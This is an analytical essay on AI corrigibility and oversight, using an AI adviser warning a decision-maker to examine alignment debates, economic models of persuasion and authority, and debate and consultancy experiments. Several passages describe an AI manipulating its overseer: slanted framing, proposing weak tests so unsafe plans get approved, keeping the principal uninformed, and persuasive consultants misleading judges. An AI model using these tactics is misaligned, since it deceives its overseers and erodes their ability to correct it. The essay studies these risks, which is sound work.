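Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also writes about AI safety, described an AI that would pass even that kind of questioning. It tells Christiano that, as it understands moral philosophy, he probably ought to value something he currently doesn't, and it offers to lay out the main arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but it overrates some kinds of argument and underrates others, and its effort to make its arguments easy to understand also makes them very convincing. Christiano could ask many questions, get honest answers, find nothing wrong and still end up persuaded of something false. Dai added that the same could happen with a belief about facts or a choice of strategy,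 so his example also covers warnings.

Cora might believe, for instance, that people understand numbers of patients better than probabilities. She would then tell Prince about ten more patients only for that reason, and would say so if he asked. If he closes the factory but would have kept it open after hearing the two rates, he has closed it because of her opinion about which wording is clearer. Economists who model strategic communication usually assume that an adviser wants something different from the person she advises, but Cora's wording can settle the decision even if she and Prince want the same thing.

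Christiano answered that people who have to settle a moral question quickly may get it wrong whether or not an AI helps them. His goal was an AI that influences people's values in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way. Such an AI could also be conservative about irreversible commitments. Dai objected that users may have little idea how they want an AI to influence them, in which case the AI's own tendencies will largely determine the values they end up with, and that small errors could compound. Christiano agreed that corrigibility did not answer these questions, which remained open, but he considered them much lower priorities.

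Prince is better protected against a bias about facts than against a bias about importance. If Cora's habits led her to exaggerate the disease, the hospital would eventually count fewer patients than she forecast, but no count could show whether she had made ten patients seem too important next to 1,200 jobs. Christiano's caution helps with both biases, provided Prince can delay the factory while he thinks.

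Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that corrigibility depended on the AI's motives. In his view, a corrigible AI wants to help people and knows enough to do it well, which includes knowing that it should help them understand its true reasoning and that it may be wrong about what they value. An AI with no ulterior motive could teach the billionaire about charities in almost any of the ways that worried Armstrong and still be corrigible. Talking up administrative costs would be incorrigible if the AI did it to make charities easier for itself to evaluate, but corrigible if it did it because it had noticed that the billionaire was very frugal. Ideally, though, it would list the approaches it expected to convince him and ask which he endorsed. Shah admitted that nobody had a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good way to test for bad motives, but he thought the problem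 was tractable.

Motive matters most over a long series of warnings. An AI that wants factories open will slant every warning the same way, while a well-meaning AI's mistakes may cancel out, unless it has a consistent bias like the one Dai described. In a single case, good motives protect Prince less. He hears the same sentence whether Cora put the jobs first because she cares about employment or because she wants to keep the factory, and he may well give the same order. Shah's suggestion of listing the approaches would help him more, because he could compare the four wordings side by side and notice that they lead toward different decisions.

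### A penalty on changing people's values

Harms faced the same difficulty in 2024, when he tried to express corrigibility as a formula. He considered it manipulative to trick someone into a false conclusion using only true sentences, or to direct their attention so that they could no longer think freely about something. But he didn't know how to define the difference between influence people object to and influence they welcome, so as a stopgap he penalised both. The score he proposed for an AI was a product:

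corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment measures how much more power the principal has because of what the AI does than if it did nothing. Power here means that the principal's values shape the world through their own actions. Similarity compares the values the principal is likely to hold, given what the AI does, with those they would be likely to hold if it did nothing. It equals 1 if the two probability distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Harms suggested e^(−D) as one possible measure, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

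The penalty favours dry warnings over moving ones, even if Prince would later be grateful for a moving one. Suppose that without Cora, Prince is equally likely to end up caring more about jobs or more about health. If she gave him a moving account of life on dialysis, the chance that he would put health first would rise to 90%. Then D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, and similarity is about 0.69. The moving account would have to empower him about 45% more than a warning that left his values alone to get the same score. A drier account that raised the chance only to 60% would have a similarity of 0.98, so it would need to empower him only 2% more.

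Harms knew that the penalty was crude. He wrote that it would discourage an AI from benign acts such as discussing the history of philosophy, and might even lead it to brainwash people into unlearning what it had taught them. He also noted that his formula did not specifically reward an AI for warning its principal about outcomes the principal had not foreseen. A reader pointed out that the penalty would stop the AI from defending people against manipulation by others. If a lobbyist was about to talk Prince out of caring about the town, Cora would lose points for preventing it. Harms agreed, and added that in an extreme case the AI might do the persuading itself. He thought it would help to compare the principal's values only at the present moment.

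Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make AI with human-like motives safe, thought the penalty was worse than Harms had admitted. Byrnes (2026) objected in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that even plainly true facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant to protect only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. The AI may tell someone that the store is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it may not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated his objection, but he had no good idea how to build that distinction into the kind of AI he works on.

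Harms's distinction allows warnings, since most of them change plans, but it also allows most framing. Prince cares equally about kidney patients whether he hears that the risk doubles or that 99.96% of people will be unaffected. The wording changes how large he thinks the danger is, and a penalty on changing terminal values doesn't cover that change.

The empowerment half of the score might do better. Harms discussed an AI that makes its principal order pizza, whatever she wants, because pizza is the easiest thing to provide. Her orders no longer depend on her values, so the formula gives her no power. By the same reasoning, a sentence takes power from Prince if it would make him close the factory whether he cared more about jobs or about health, but he keeps some power if his orders would still depend on his values. This would be useful for comparing wordings if the formula were sound.

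In 2025 Harms withdrew the formula for power. It took how good the world was in one imaginary case and subtracted how good it was in another. Because of how he had set up the cases, the principal's orders matched their values in the subtracted case, but not necessarily in the other. An AI could therefore raise its score by making the world as terrible as possible whenever it found that the orders matched the values. In real life people's orders usually do match their values, so the AI would usually do this. Harms advised discarding the formalism except as a cautionary tale. The mistake was in the empowerment half, so it is not evidence against the penalty on value change, which he had already called inadequate.

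Harms is also less hopeful than he was that developers could build an imperfectly corrigible AI and fix it by trial and error. He now expects that, without a much better theory of how minds work, visible signs of trouble will disappear long before the trouble does. Slanted warnings might be especially hard to catch by trial and error, because a principal who accepts one has no reason to complain.

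### Counsel and manipulation

Byrnes suspects that nobody will find a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into an AI. He thinks people distinguish advice from manipulation by asking whose free will an action ultimately came from. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people feel that the act came from Bob's will. This intuition treats free will as a cause that has no causes of its own, but even a person's deepest desires come from their biology, their surroundings and what others have told them. The better an AI could predict Prince, the less sense it would make to ask whether an order was really his.

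Byrnes adds that people call an influence "counsel" or "inspiration" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't. An AI might therefore gradually shift people's desires to suit its own goal while classifying this as helpful counsel.

One remedy would be an AI that provides relevant information but has no opinion about what people end up wanting. Byrnes sees a lot of merit in this idea but rejects it. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover things that are true and important and explain them to people, and he doubts that a brain-like AI could explain something new and unintuitive "without caring whether the person winds up understanding it". He wants it to behave like a disagreeable nerd who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Such an AI would be trying to change what people believe, and their beliefs affect what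 they want. He limits this argument to brain-like AI and offers no opinion on language models.

His point applies strongly to warnings about unfamiliar harms. If Cora didn't care whether Prince understood her, she could recite all 200,000 steps of her argument and consider him warned.

Some of Byrnes's readers thought he was too pessimistic. One pointed out that some cases are clear, such as when people consent to therapy or life coaching. Another replied that a fair number of those people later feel manipulated by their therapist or coach. A third suggested telling the AI to report anything it does that its user might consider manipulative. An AI fond of pink ponies would then admit that it kept presenting possible futures in ways that made ponies look good, and the user could tell it to stop. The objection was that the AI might manipulate the user into never asking.

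Cora could make such a report in one sentence, saying that she had put the jobs first and why. The report wouldn't help if she didn't realise that her wording was slanted. Another reader made the similar point that the disagreeable nerd is hard to tell apart from a sincere conspiracy theorist who tries just as hard to make people understand.

The proposal that suits warnings best, suggested by a reader, is that the AI should try to make people fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not try to influence the conclusion they reach. If someone fully understood a powerful argument the AI had discovered but dismissed it out of bias, the AI would not try to get around the bias. Byrnes is right that beliefs and desires affect each other, so better understanding might still change what Prince wants. But Cora would aim to help him understand and assess the forecast, whichever order that led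 him to give, and would leave him to weigh it.

In the kidney disease case, Cora could check his understanding by asking how many people will fall ill with the factory and without it, how many live in the town, and what each way of preventing the disease would cost. If he had heard only that the risk doubles, or only the 99.96% figure, he could answer none of these questions. "Ten more people" would tell him the difference between the first two numbers but not the numbers themselves. Cora would have to keep explaining until he could answer every question, and by then her choice of opening sentence would probably matter much less.

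Cora might still influence Prince through emphasis. Under another reader's guideline, an AI that thinks people are about to make a mistake should openly leave a note explaining its worry, rather than frame the discussion to get a different result. For Cora, that would mean giving Prince the figures in the format he had chosen and adding separately that she thinks he should install the filter. He could then give her opinion as much weight as he liked.

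Christiano and colleagues offered a more elaborate test in their report on the diamond in the vault. According to one of Byrnes's readers, who was not confident of having understood it, the AI should take an action only if the person's possible future selves, one for each action the AI could take, approve of it on the whole. In the factory example, there would be four future Princes, each of whom had heard a different one of the four sentences and then questioned an AI that answers honestly. Cora could use a sentence only if the four approved of it overall, so winning over the Prince who had heard it would not be enough. The reader guessed that the test would work in practice if people could hand the judging to a trustworthy AI in time, but would give terrible results for extremely intelligent AIs if humans always had to do the judging.

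Cora can aim for Prince to understand her forecast only if he is able to. If it rested on the unnamed property of soil microbes, she would have to choose a simplified explanation for him to act on, and her choice could settle the decision.

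## Models of a decision-maker who cannot check an adviser

Suppose Prince gives Cora 1,000 orders, and 20 of them would do serious harm if she carried them out. Her forecasts are good but imperfect, so she warns him about 18 of the 20 harmful orders and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. Each harm loses 50 units of value, and cancelling a harmless order loses 1 unit because the work doesn't get done. Prince receives 67 warnings, and only 18 of them (27%) are right.

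If he cancels every order she warns him about, he loses 49 units on harmless orders and 100 on the two harms she misses, or 149 in all. If he ignores every warning, he loses 1,000 units on the 20 harms.

He could also judge each warning for himself. Let q be the probability that he judges a warning correctly, whether it is true or false. He then wrongly dismisses a share 1 − q of the 18 true warnings, which costs 900(1 − q), and wrongly heeds the same share of the 49 false ones, which costs 49(1 − q). With the two missed harms, he loses

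100 + 949(1 − q)

This is less than 149 only if q is above 900/949, or about 95%. An overseer who is right 90% of the time would lose 195, which is 46 more than if he had cancelled every order. Below 95%, Prince should always heed the warnings. He still gives the orders and signs the cancellations, but Cora decides which orders go ahead. Doctors often override most of the alerts their computers show them, which would increase Prince's losses here.

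The greater the possible harm, the more accurate Prince has to be for his judgement to help. If the harm were a loss of 5 units, his judgement would help once he was right about 65% of the time. If it were a loss of 500, he would have to be right more than 99.4% of the time. His judgement is therefore least useful on the most dangerous orders, where people most want a human to decide.

A single value of q doesn't account for anything the overseer knows that the AI doesn't. Suppose ten of the false warnings are about danger to workers in a building that Prince has already emptied. If he dismisses those ten and heeds the rest, he loses 139 instead of 149. But he has to be sure, because dismissing one true warning loses him 50, more than he would save by dismissing all 49 false ones.

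Prince also needs to know how often Cora is right. This is hard to find out if he heeds her, because he never learns whether an order he cancelled would have done harm. He could let a few of these orders run as an experiment, but on average he would lose about 13 units more on each one than if he cancelled it.

### An adviser with slightly different aims

The calculation leaves out what Cora wants. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser whose aims differ a little from those of the person she advises. She knows something he doesn't, she can say anything without penalty, and he can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

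In the standard example, the adviser's information is a number m that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Here it measures how dangerous the factory's by-product is. Prince chooses a level of protection, y, and wants it to match the danger, so he loses (y − m)². Cora is a little more cautious and wants protection of m + b, where b is her bias, so she loses (y − m − b)². Here b is 0.05.

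If Prince took her reports at face value, she would add 0.05 to each. He knows this, so he would subtract 0.05, and she would then have a reason to add 0.10. He therefore can't trust an exact report, but he can trust a vague one. Suppose she says only "slight", "moderate" or "severe", each word covers a range of m, and Prince sets y to the middle of the range he hears. She will use the words honestly if, at each boundary, she equally likes the levels he would set for the two neighbouring ranges. Her preferred level there, which is b above the boundary, must then be halfway between the middles of the two ranges, so each range must be 4b wider than the one below it.

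With b at 0.05, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges of widths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 fill the scale exactly, with cut points at 0.133 and 0.467. Four won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole scale. Cora can therefore send at most three different messages, however many words she knows. Her most alarming word, "severe", is also her least precise. It covers more than half of the scale, so a by-product at 0.5 and one at 0.95 get the same warning. She might convey even less, because if Prince expects her words to mean nothing and ignores them, she has no reason to choose them carefully.

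Crawford and Sobel proved that, under general assumptions, honest communication uses ranges like these. They also showed that, under further assumptions, the person advised does better as the two people's aims come closer, provided the two use as many ranges as possible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the proof that such ranges exist and corrected it, so the theorem stands.

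With three messages, Prince's average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if Cora told him nothing. If he let her set the level, he would lose only b², or 0.0025. Her small bias hurts him more by making her reports vague than it would by affecting her choices. So he again does better to let her decide, as long as the bias is small. If b were 0.3, she couldn't tell him anything useful, and he would lose 0.09 by letting her choose but only 0.083 by choosing without her advice.

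To use any of this, Prince has to know the size and direction of Cora's bias and understand every word she uses, and the danger must lie on a single scale. Few of these conditions would hold for an AI whose reasoning exceeds its overseer's.

Crawford and Sobel also assume that the adviser already has her information. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, studied an adviser who must spend resources to get it, and found that she passes on everything she learns, because she has no reason to spend resources on a distinction she won't report. This result might apply to an AI that runs a simulation for one factory, if the simulation takes a lot of computing. It fits less well if the AI's forecast is a side effect of general training, because the AI would then have the information whether or not it meant to share it.

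Other economists assume that an adviser can withhold information but can't lie, because whatever she reports is verifiable. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes this as the other main approach. Prince can then learn from Cora's silence, and if he assumes the worst about anything she leaves out, she has a reason to tell him. Assuming the worst would be a good rule for an overseer who could verify what he heard.

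### A loyal adviser with few words

Now suppose Cora wants exactly what Prince wants, but he can distinguish only k different messages. She should divide the scale into k equal ranges. Prince acts on the middle of the range she names, and the average squared distance from the middle of a range of width w is w²/12. Since w is 1/k, his average loss is

1/(12k²)

With two messages, the decision-maker's loss is about 0.021, more than the 0.016 he lost with the biased adviser. So a perfectly loyal AI with only two messages he can understand serves him worse than a slightly biased one with an unlimited vocabulary.

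When harm varies along a single scale, a few more messages make the loss small, and ten reduce it to less than 0.001. But many harms vary along more than one scale. Suppose the consequences of the factory vary along ten independent scales, and Prince can distinguish 1,024 messages. That is just enough to tell him which half of each scale the truth lies in, so he knows no more about each scale than he would with two messages about that scale alone. If there were only one scale, the same 1,024 messages would reduce his loss to less than one ten-millionth.

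Since Cora shares his aims, he would lose nothing by letting her decide. This is the strongest argument for obeying a loyal AI, but it holds only if the AI is loyal, which a person limited to two messages would have difficulty checking.

The formula assumes that Cora and Prince both know which messages he understands. *Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) drops that assumption. In its model, which messages a person can use and understand is private information. The paper distinguishes what a message indicates about the world from the action it brings about, and shows that uncertainty about language makes the two differ. If Cora calls the by-product "dangerous", Prince can't tell whether that is the most accurate word she has or one she chose because she thought he wouldn't follow a better one. If he keeps the order, she can't tell whether he accepted the danger or didn't understand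 the word.

The published version of *Language Barriers* (2013) reports that people with common interests can generally still communicate, but that communication may be severely impaired even if both know that their language is adequate and both know that the other knows it. Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, found that two people may both know that they have enough messages to convey everything important and still be unable to reach the best outcome, because one of them is unsure what the other knows. Cora's habit of triple-checking that Prince understands is a sensible response, because it shows both of them what he has understood. These models omit one of the harder problems in the soil example, which is that Prince has never had the concept that the missing word would name.

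### Persuasion by choosing the evidence

An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing what evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) starts with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report everything his investigation finds, but he chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The court initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if that rises to at least 50%.

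With no investigation, the court never convicts. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the court convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3 in 7 innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones look guilty, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The court knows this, so it works out that a defendant who looks guilty has a 50% chance of being guilty, and convicts. It therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% of all defendants are innocent.

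This is possible because a rational person's beliefs only have to average out to their starting belief. Here the court is certain of innocence 40% of the time and 50% sure of guilt the other 60%, which averages to its starting belief of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the court starts with a belief μ in guilt and convicts only when its belief is at least t, the highest conviction rate the prosecutor can get is μ/t.

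The court gains nothing from the investigation. Without it, the court would acquit everyone and be right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, the court correctly acquits 40 and correctly convicts 30, which is also 70.

An AI that wanted its plans approved could treat Prince the same way. Suppose 30% of its plans are safe and he approves any plan that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The AI could propose tests that every safe plan passes and that 3 in 7 unsafe plans also pass. In the experiment with the glass column of soil, it might suggest running the column for three weeks when the damage often takes six weeks to appear. Every result would be genuine, and Prince would approve 60% of the plans even if he were immune to framing and gave the same answer to all four warnings about kidney disease.

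He can defend himself by demanding stronger evidence. If he approves only plans that are at least 90% likely to be safe, the AI can get at most a third of plans approved (0.3/0.9), and only by proposing much stricter tests. Out of every 100 plans, he would then approve 30 safe ones and about 3 unsafe ones, so he would decide correctly about 97 times instead of 70. This works only if the AI believes he will keep to the rule. If it expects him to approve plans that are only 50% likely to be safe, it has no reason to offer a stricter test.

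Kamenica and Gentzkow admit that their model gives the persuader an unusual power to commit to honest reporting, but they argue that real institutions sometimes enforce such a commitment. The United States Supreme Court requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling anyone. They also show that no other form of communication between the same two people would give the persuader a larger gain. An AI could therefore persuade a rational overseer who starts at 30% at most 60% of the time.

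The ceiling doesn't protect an overseer who misunderstands the test. The court in the example knows that 3 in 7 innocent defendants will look guilty. If Prince can't understand the test, he doesn't know how many unsafe plans pass it. If he wrongly thinks the test is infallible, the AI can propose one that every plan passes and get approval every time.

The model also requires the persuader and the person persuaded to start with the same beliefs. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara give an example in which a politician who shares a bureaucrat's beliefs can't design any experiment to make the bureaucrat work harder on average. They then show that different starting beliefs can make persuasion worthwhile. An AI that knows far more than its overseer will rarely share the overseer's starting beliefs. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) changes the assumption differently,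 by studying an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the prior probability of guilt, though the court does.

The model may be hard to apply to AI at all. In a thread called *Bayesian persuasion* on the forum LessWrong, an economist new to AI alignment suggested it as a way to think about persuasive AI. One objection in the thread is that the mathematics requires a list of the possible states of the world, which will usually be practically impossible to make. A court needs to list only innocent and guilty, but nobody has a list of everything a factory could do to a town.

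### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but often little control of it. A principal can always overrule a subordinate, but she won't want to if he knows much more than she does and their aims are similar enough.

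In their model, principal and agent choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Each of them can raise their own probability at a growing cost. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. If the agent's favourite goes ahead instead, she can expect only a fraction α of that, so α measures how well his aims fit hers. Her expected payoff is

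E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project. If only the agent is informed, she approves whatever he recommends, because choosing for herself might turn out worse. He then has real authority, with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose Prince informs himself about 2% of decisions and Cora about 95%. Prince then really makes 2% of the decisions and Cora makes 93%. In the remaining 5% neither of them knows enough, and nothing happens.

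The principal keeps learning until the cost of a little more knowledge equals its value, (1 − αe)·B. That value is 0.75·B when α and e are both 0.5, but only about 0.15·B when the agent is well aligned and very capable, with α at 0.9 and e at 0.95. So Prince has less reason to inform himself about Cora's work as she becomes more capable and more loyal. This can happen without laziness or carelessness on his part, since he is correctly comparing the cost of study with its benefit.

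Aghion and Tirole also ask whether the agent would help the principal become informed. If she is informed, her choice gives him a fraction β of the benefit he would get from his favourite project. If she isn't, he gets his favourite with probability e, the chance that he is informed himself. So he wants her to be informed only if β is greater than e. An agent who is informed 95% of the time would rather keep her ignorant unless her choices gave him at least 95% of the benefit of his own. An AI with corrigibility as its only goal would have no favourite projects, which is what Harms intends. But if training left it with even a slight preference of its own, it would lose its reason to inform people as it became more capable.

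A principal can sometimes use her formal authority to get information. Suppose she knows that one of the projects would lose her money, but not which one. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her that his recommendation isn't that one. This requires what economists call hard information, which is information she can verify once she has it. Cora could show Prince an invoice or a laboratory result, but not the pattern in thousands of soil records that her forecast depends on.

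In the main model, an uninformed principal loses nothing by approving, because any project an informed agent recommends is worth at least something to her. That assumption doesn't fit an AI that might recommend a disaster. The model's agents also propose projects, whereas under warn-then-comply Prince gives the order and Cora only objects. Cora's real authority is the power to stop things, so it doesn't extend to harms she fails to mention.

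Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency increase a subordinate's real authority. They mention company directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them and usually have to approve it. Prince would be in a similar position if he first heard about the factory when Cora asked him to confirm the order.

### The effort of understanding

Whether information is hard, meaning that its recipient can verify it, depends partly on the effort that people put into communicating and understanding it. *Modes of Communication* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2005) develops this idea with the example of a new theorem and its thirty-page proof. A reader with one minute to spare, or with little knowledge of mathematics, can judge only whether the author is likely to be right. With more time, skill and interest, and a clearer proof, the same reader could check the theorem.

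They let p be the probability that the listener understands, x the adviser's effort to explain, and y the listener's effort to follow. In their simplest version

p = xy

Because the efforts multiply, neither person's effort is enough on its own. If Cora explains as well as anyone could (x = 1) but Prince can manage only y = 0.1, he understands one explanation in ten.

The adviser in the model wants a yes. The action benefits the listener by r_H with probability α, and otherwise does him harm, so that his payoff is a negative number r_L. A listener who has understood nothing should still say yes if α is at least

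α* = −r_L / (r_H − r_L)

If Prince gains 1 from a good plan and loses 3 from a bad one, α* is 0.75. When α is below that, the adviser has to convince him, so she explains and he listens. When α is above it, he will approve the plan without an explanation, and hearing one could only lead him to refuse, so she doesn't explain and he has nothing to listen to.

Prince can be worse off with a more trustworthy adviser. Suppose α is just under 0.75 and each of them makes an effort of 0.8. Prince understands 64% of the time, and his expected gain is 0.64 × 0.75 × 1, or 0.48, minus the cost of listening. If α rises just past 0.75, he approves everything and gains almost nothing, because the losses from bad plans nearly cancel the gains from good ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow also found that two people can communicate less when their interests are closer, in contrast to earlier work such as Crawford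 and Sobel's.

Evidence about the adviser's expertise or integrity, which Dewatripont and Tirole call a cue, has a similar effect. A mildly favourable cue makes the listener pay more attention to her arguments, an unfavourable one makes him pay less, and a very favourable one makes him stop listening and approve. They compare their results with psychology experiments in which people examined arguments more closely when the issue affected them personally, and less closely when they were one of several evaluators. A committee of overseers might therefore read each warning less carefully than a single overseer would.

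The problem arises because the listener only has to say yes or no. Explanation doesn't break down when he must understand the message to act on it, as a programmer must understand a mentor's lesson. People could put Prince in that position by letting him confirm an order despite a warning only after he restates the warning correctly. This would take him time, and he would have to give up every good order whose warning he couldn't understand.

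He might instead treat his own failure to understand as a bad sign. Dewatripont and Tirole show that this can be self-fulfilling if the adviser knows whether the plan is good for him and α isn't too high. She explains good plans carefully because he will reject whatever he doesn't follow. But if the adviser were an AI far more capable than he is, he would fail to follow many good plans however hard it tried to explain them, and so would reject them.

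In the model, the adviser gains if the decision-maker says yes. An AI trained to get its plans approved would resemble this adviser, but Cora would go on explaining after Prince had made up his mind. The model also treats understanding as all or nothing, so it cannot represent a listener who understands the predicted deaths but not the mechanism that would cause them.

### What a novice can know about an expert

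Each of these models gives Prince some knowledge of how reliable Cora is or what she wants. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a novice could get such knowledge. The question goes back at least to Plato, whose Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has substantially more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people, and who can use that knowledge to answer new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, whether or not they are.

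Goldman was replying partly to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman's counterexample is a juror choosing between two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looked for similar evidence that a novice could use when experts disagree and the novice doesn't understand the subject well enough to judge who is right.

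Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, lists the five kinds of evidence that Goldman proposed:

- how well each expert rebuts the other;
- whether other experts agree;
- how people qualified to assess expertise rate them;
- what interests and biases they have;
- how often they have been right before.

Levy thinks people do use such evidence, and that it is relevant. But he argues that novices lack the expertise to use it to decide whom to trust from scratch, so in practice it only extends trust they already have. Prince has a further problem, because Goldman's novice chooses between two experts, while Prince may have only Cora and must decide whether to rely on her at all.

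Cora's skill in argument would tell him very little about whether her forecast was right, because she would sound fluent either way. Levy points out that such skill shows familiarity with a subject and rhetorical ability, and that a well-prepared debater will outshine an expert who debates badly.

Prince would learn little more from other experts' agreement with his adviser if they were copies of her. Suppose he thinks a harm is as likely as not, and three independent experts, each right 90% of the time, all predict it. The odds are 729 to 1 that they are right. If the three are copies that always make the same mistakes, the odds are only 9 to 1, the same as for one expert. If the copies' answers can vary by chance, their agreement would show that the answer is stable, but they would still share any errors that came from their training.

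Coady (2006) argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle that experts add no weight if they aren't independent is not true in general. Someone who has compared several experts and chosen to follow one does seem to provide evidence in that expert's favour, but a copy of an AI has made no such choice. An AI from another company would be a better second opinion, though companies train their systems on much of the same text, and a novice can't easily tell how often the two would be wrong together. Levy similarly says that scientists must rely on one another, and that it takes knowledge of the field to see when they do so too much.

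Few people would be qualified to assess Cora. If no person understands soil as well as she does, nobody can examine her as a professor examines a student. People could still do what the juror does, checking whether she had data on this kind of soil and asking her questions whose answers they already know. This would test her competence where the answers are known, but would leave the twenty-year forecast untested.

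Prince can still get some evidence about Cora's interests. He can find out who built her, whether that company also sells factories, and what it rewarded her for in training. He could learn more about a human expert's interests, because he knows roughly what people want and can look for a payment or a grudge. He doesn't have the same general knowledge of what an AI wants after training, and Cora's copies will share any bias she has.

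Cora's track record remains the most useful evidence, and having many copies of her helps build it. If 300 copies each make a forecast that people can check within a week, and all 300 are right, Prince can be about 95% confident that she errs less than 1% of the time on forecasts of that kind. A human expert might need years to build such a record. But the record covers only similar forecasts, and it lacks the outcomes Prince most needs, because the orders he cancelled on her advice were never carried out. He could fill some of this gap by giving her records of towns where factories opened decades ago, cut off at the opening date, and asking her what happened next. He would have to make sure that she hadn't read about those towns in training.

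## Experiments on judging the claims of stronger AI systems

Prince could test Cora by asking her about towns whose history he already knew. Researchers test ways of overseeing AI in a similar way. They choose questions whose answers they know but a judge doesn't, let a more knowledgeable AI advise the judge, and count how often the judge picks the right answer.

### Consultancy and debate

Researchers call the method sandwiching because the adviser is more able than the judge but less able than the experts who supply the correct answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial in which people chatted with an unreliable language model about difficult questions. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it.

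Sandwiching needs questions whose answers somebody can check. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, points out that scalable oversight is meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate, so nobody can easily verify that a method works on them. Experimenters therefore use easier questions and put the judge at an artificial disadvantage, either by hiding a document from the judge or by choosing a less capable one.

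In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer the experimenters assigned, and the judge may ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In debate, two equally capable advisers argue for different answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Some judges answer without advice, which shows how much they already knew or could guess.

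Under warn-then-comply, Prince's position is closer to consultancy, because he hears one adviser and no opponent. Cora is honest, though, and a consultant often isn't, so the consultancy results suggest how he would do if he couldn't assume she was honest.

In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate, Samuel Bowman said he wants a human to have fully understood why an AI's answer is correct whenever people rely on it, without deferring much to the AI. This goal is more ambitious than picking right answers, and experiments rarely measure it because a choice between two answers is much easier to score.

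### Judges who could not read the story

The best-known positive result comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Judges saw a question, two possible answers and a transcript of at most 900 words, but not the story. The advisers were language models that could read the story and quote from it, and a software tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Some judges were language models and others were people, 21 of whom passed the researchers' training and selection.

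| Judges | No advice | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the stories get about 89% of such questions right, so debate almost made up for not having the text. Letting judges question the debaters didn't raise their accuracy further. When people judged a debate wrongly, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had chosen its quotations badly.

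Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for example by having one model write up to 16 versions of an argument and another choose the one most likely to win the judge over. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because the debater with the true answer gained more from the extra skill. More persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because consultants with the wrong answer gained more. So if Cora were Prince's only adviser and training rewarded her for getting his agreement, he might judge worse as she improved.

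When Khan and colleagues counted only the debate judgements in which people were at least 75% sure, which covered 65% of the questions, accuracy rose to 94%. In the example of the 1,000 orders, Prince had to judge about 95% of the warnings correctly before his own judgement was worth using at all. The questions are different, but the comparison shows that people can do much better than guessing and still not be accurate enough to judge warnings about dangerous orders.

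Judges in these experiments succeeded if they chose the correct answer. They also wrote explanations, which the researchers used to choose annotators and study mistakes. A judge could choose correctly while understanding little of the story, by noticing that only one side had verified quotations.

The verified quotations are important because, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater with the wrong answer could otherwise invent a different story in which it was right. A forecast about Prince's valley could be invented in the same way. Debaters could quote old soil records and a tool could verify the quotations, but no existing text could confirm what the waste will do in year six.

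### Judges who had all the information

A superhuman AI might outthink its overseer even when both have the same facts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues came closer to testing this case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used language models as judges on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science, logic and questions about images. On most of these sets, the judge saw everything the advisers saw but was usually a weaker model.

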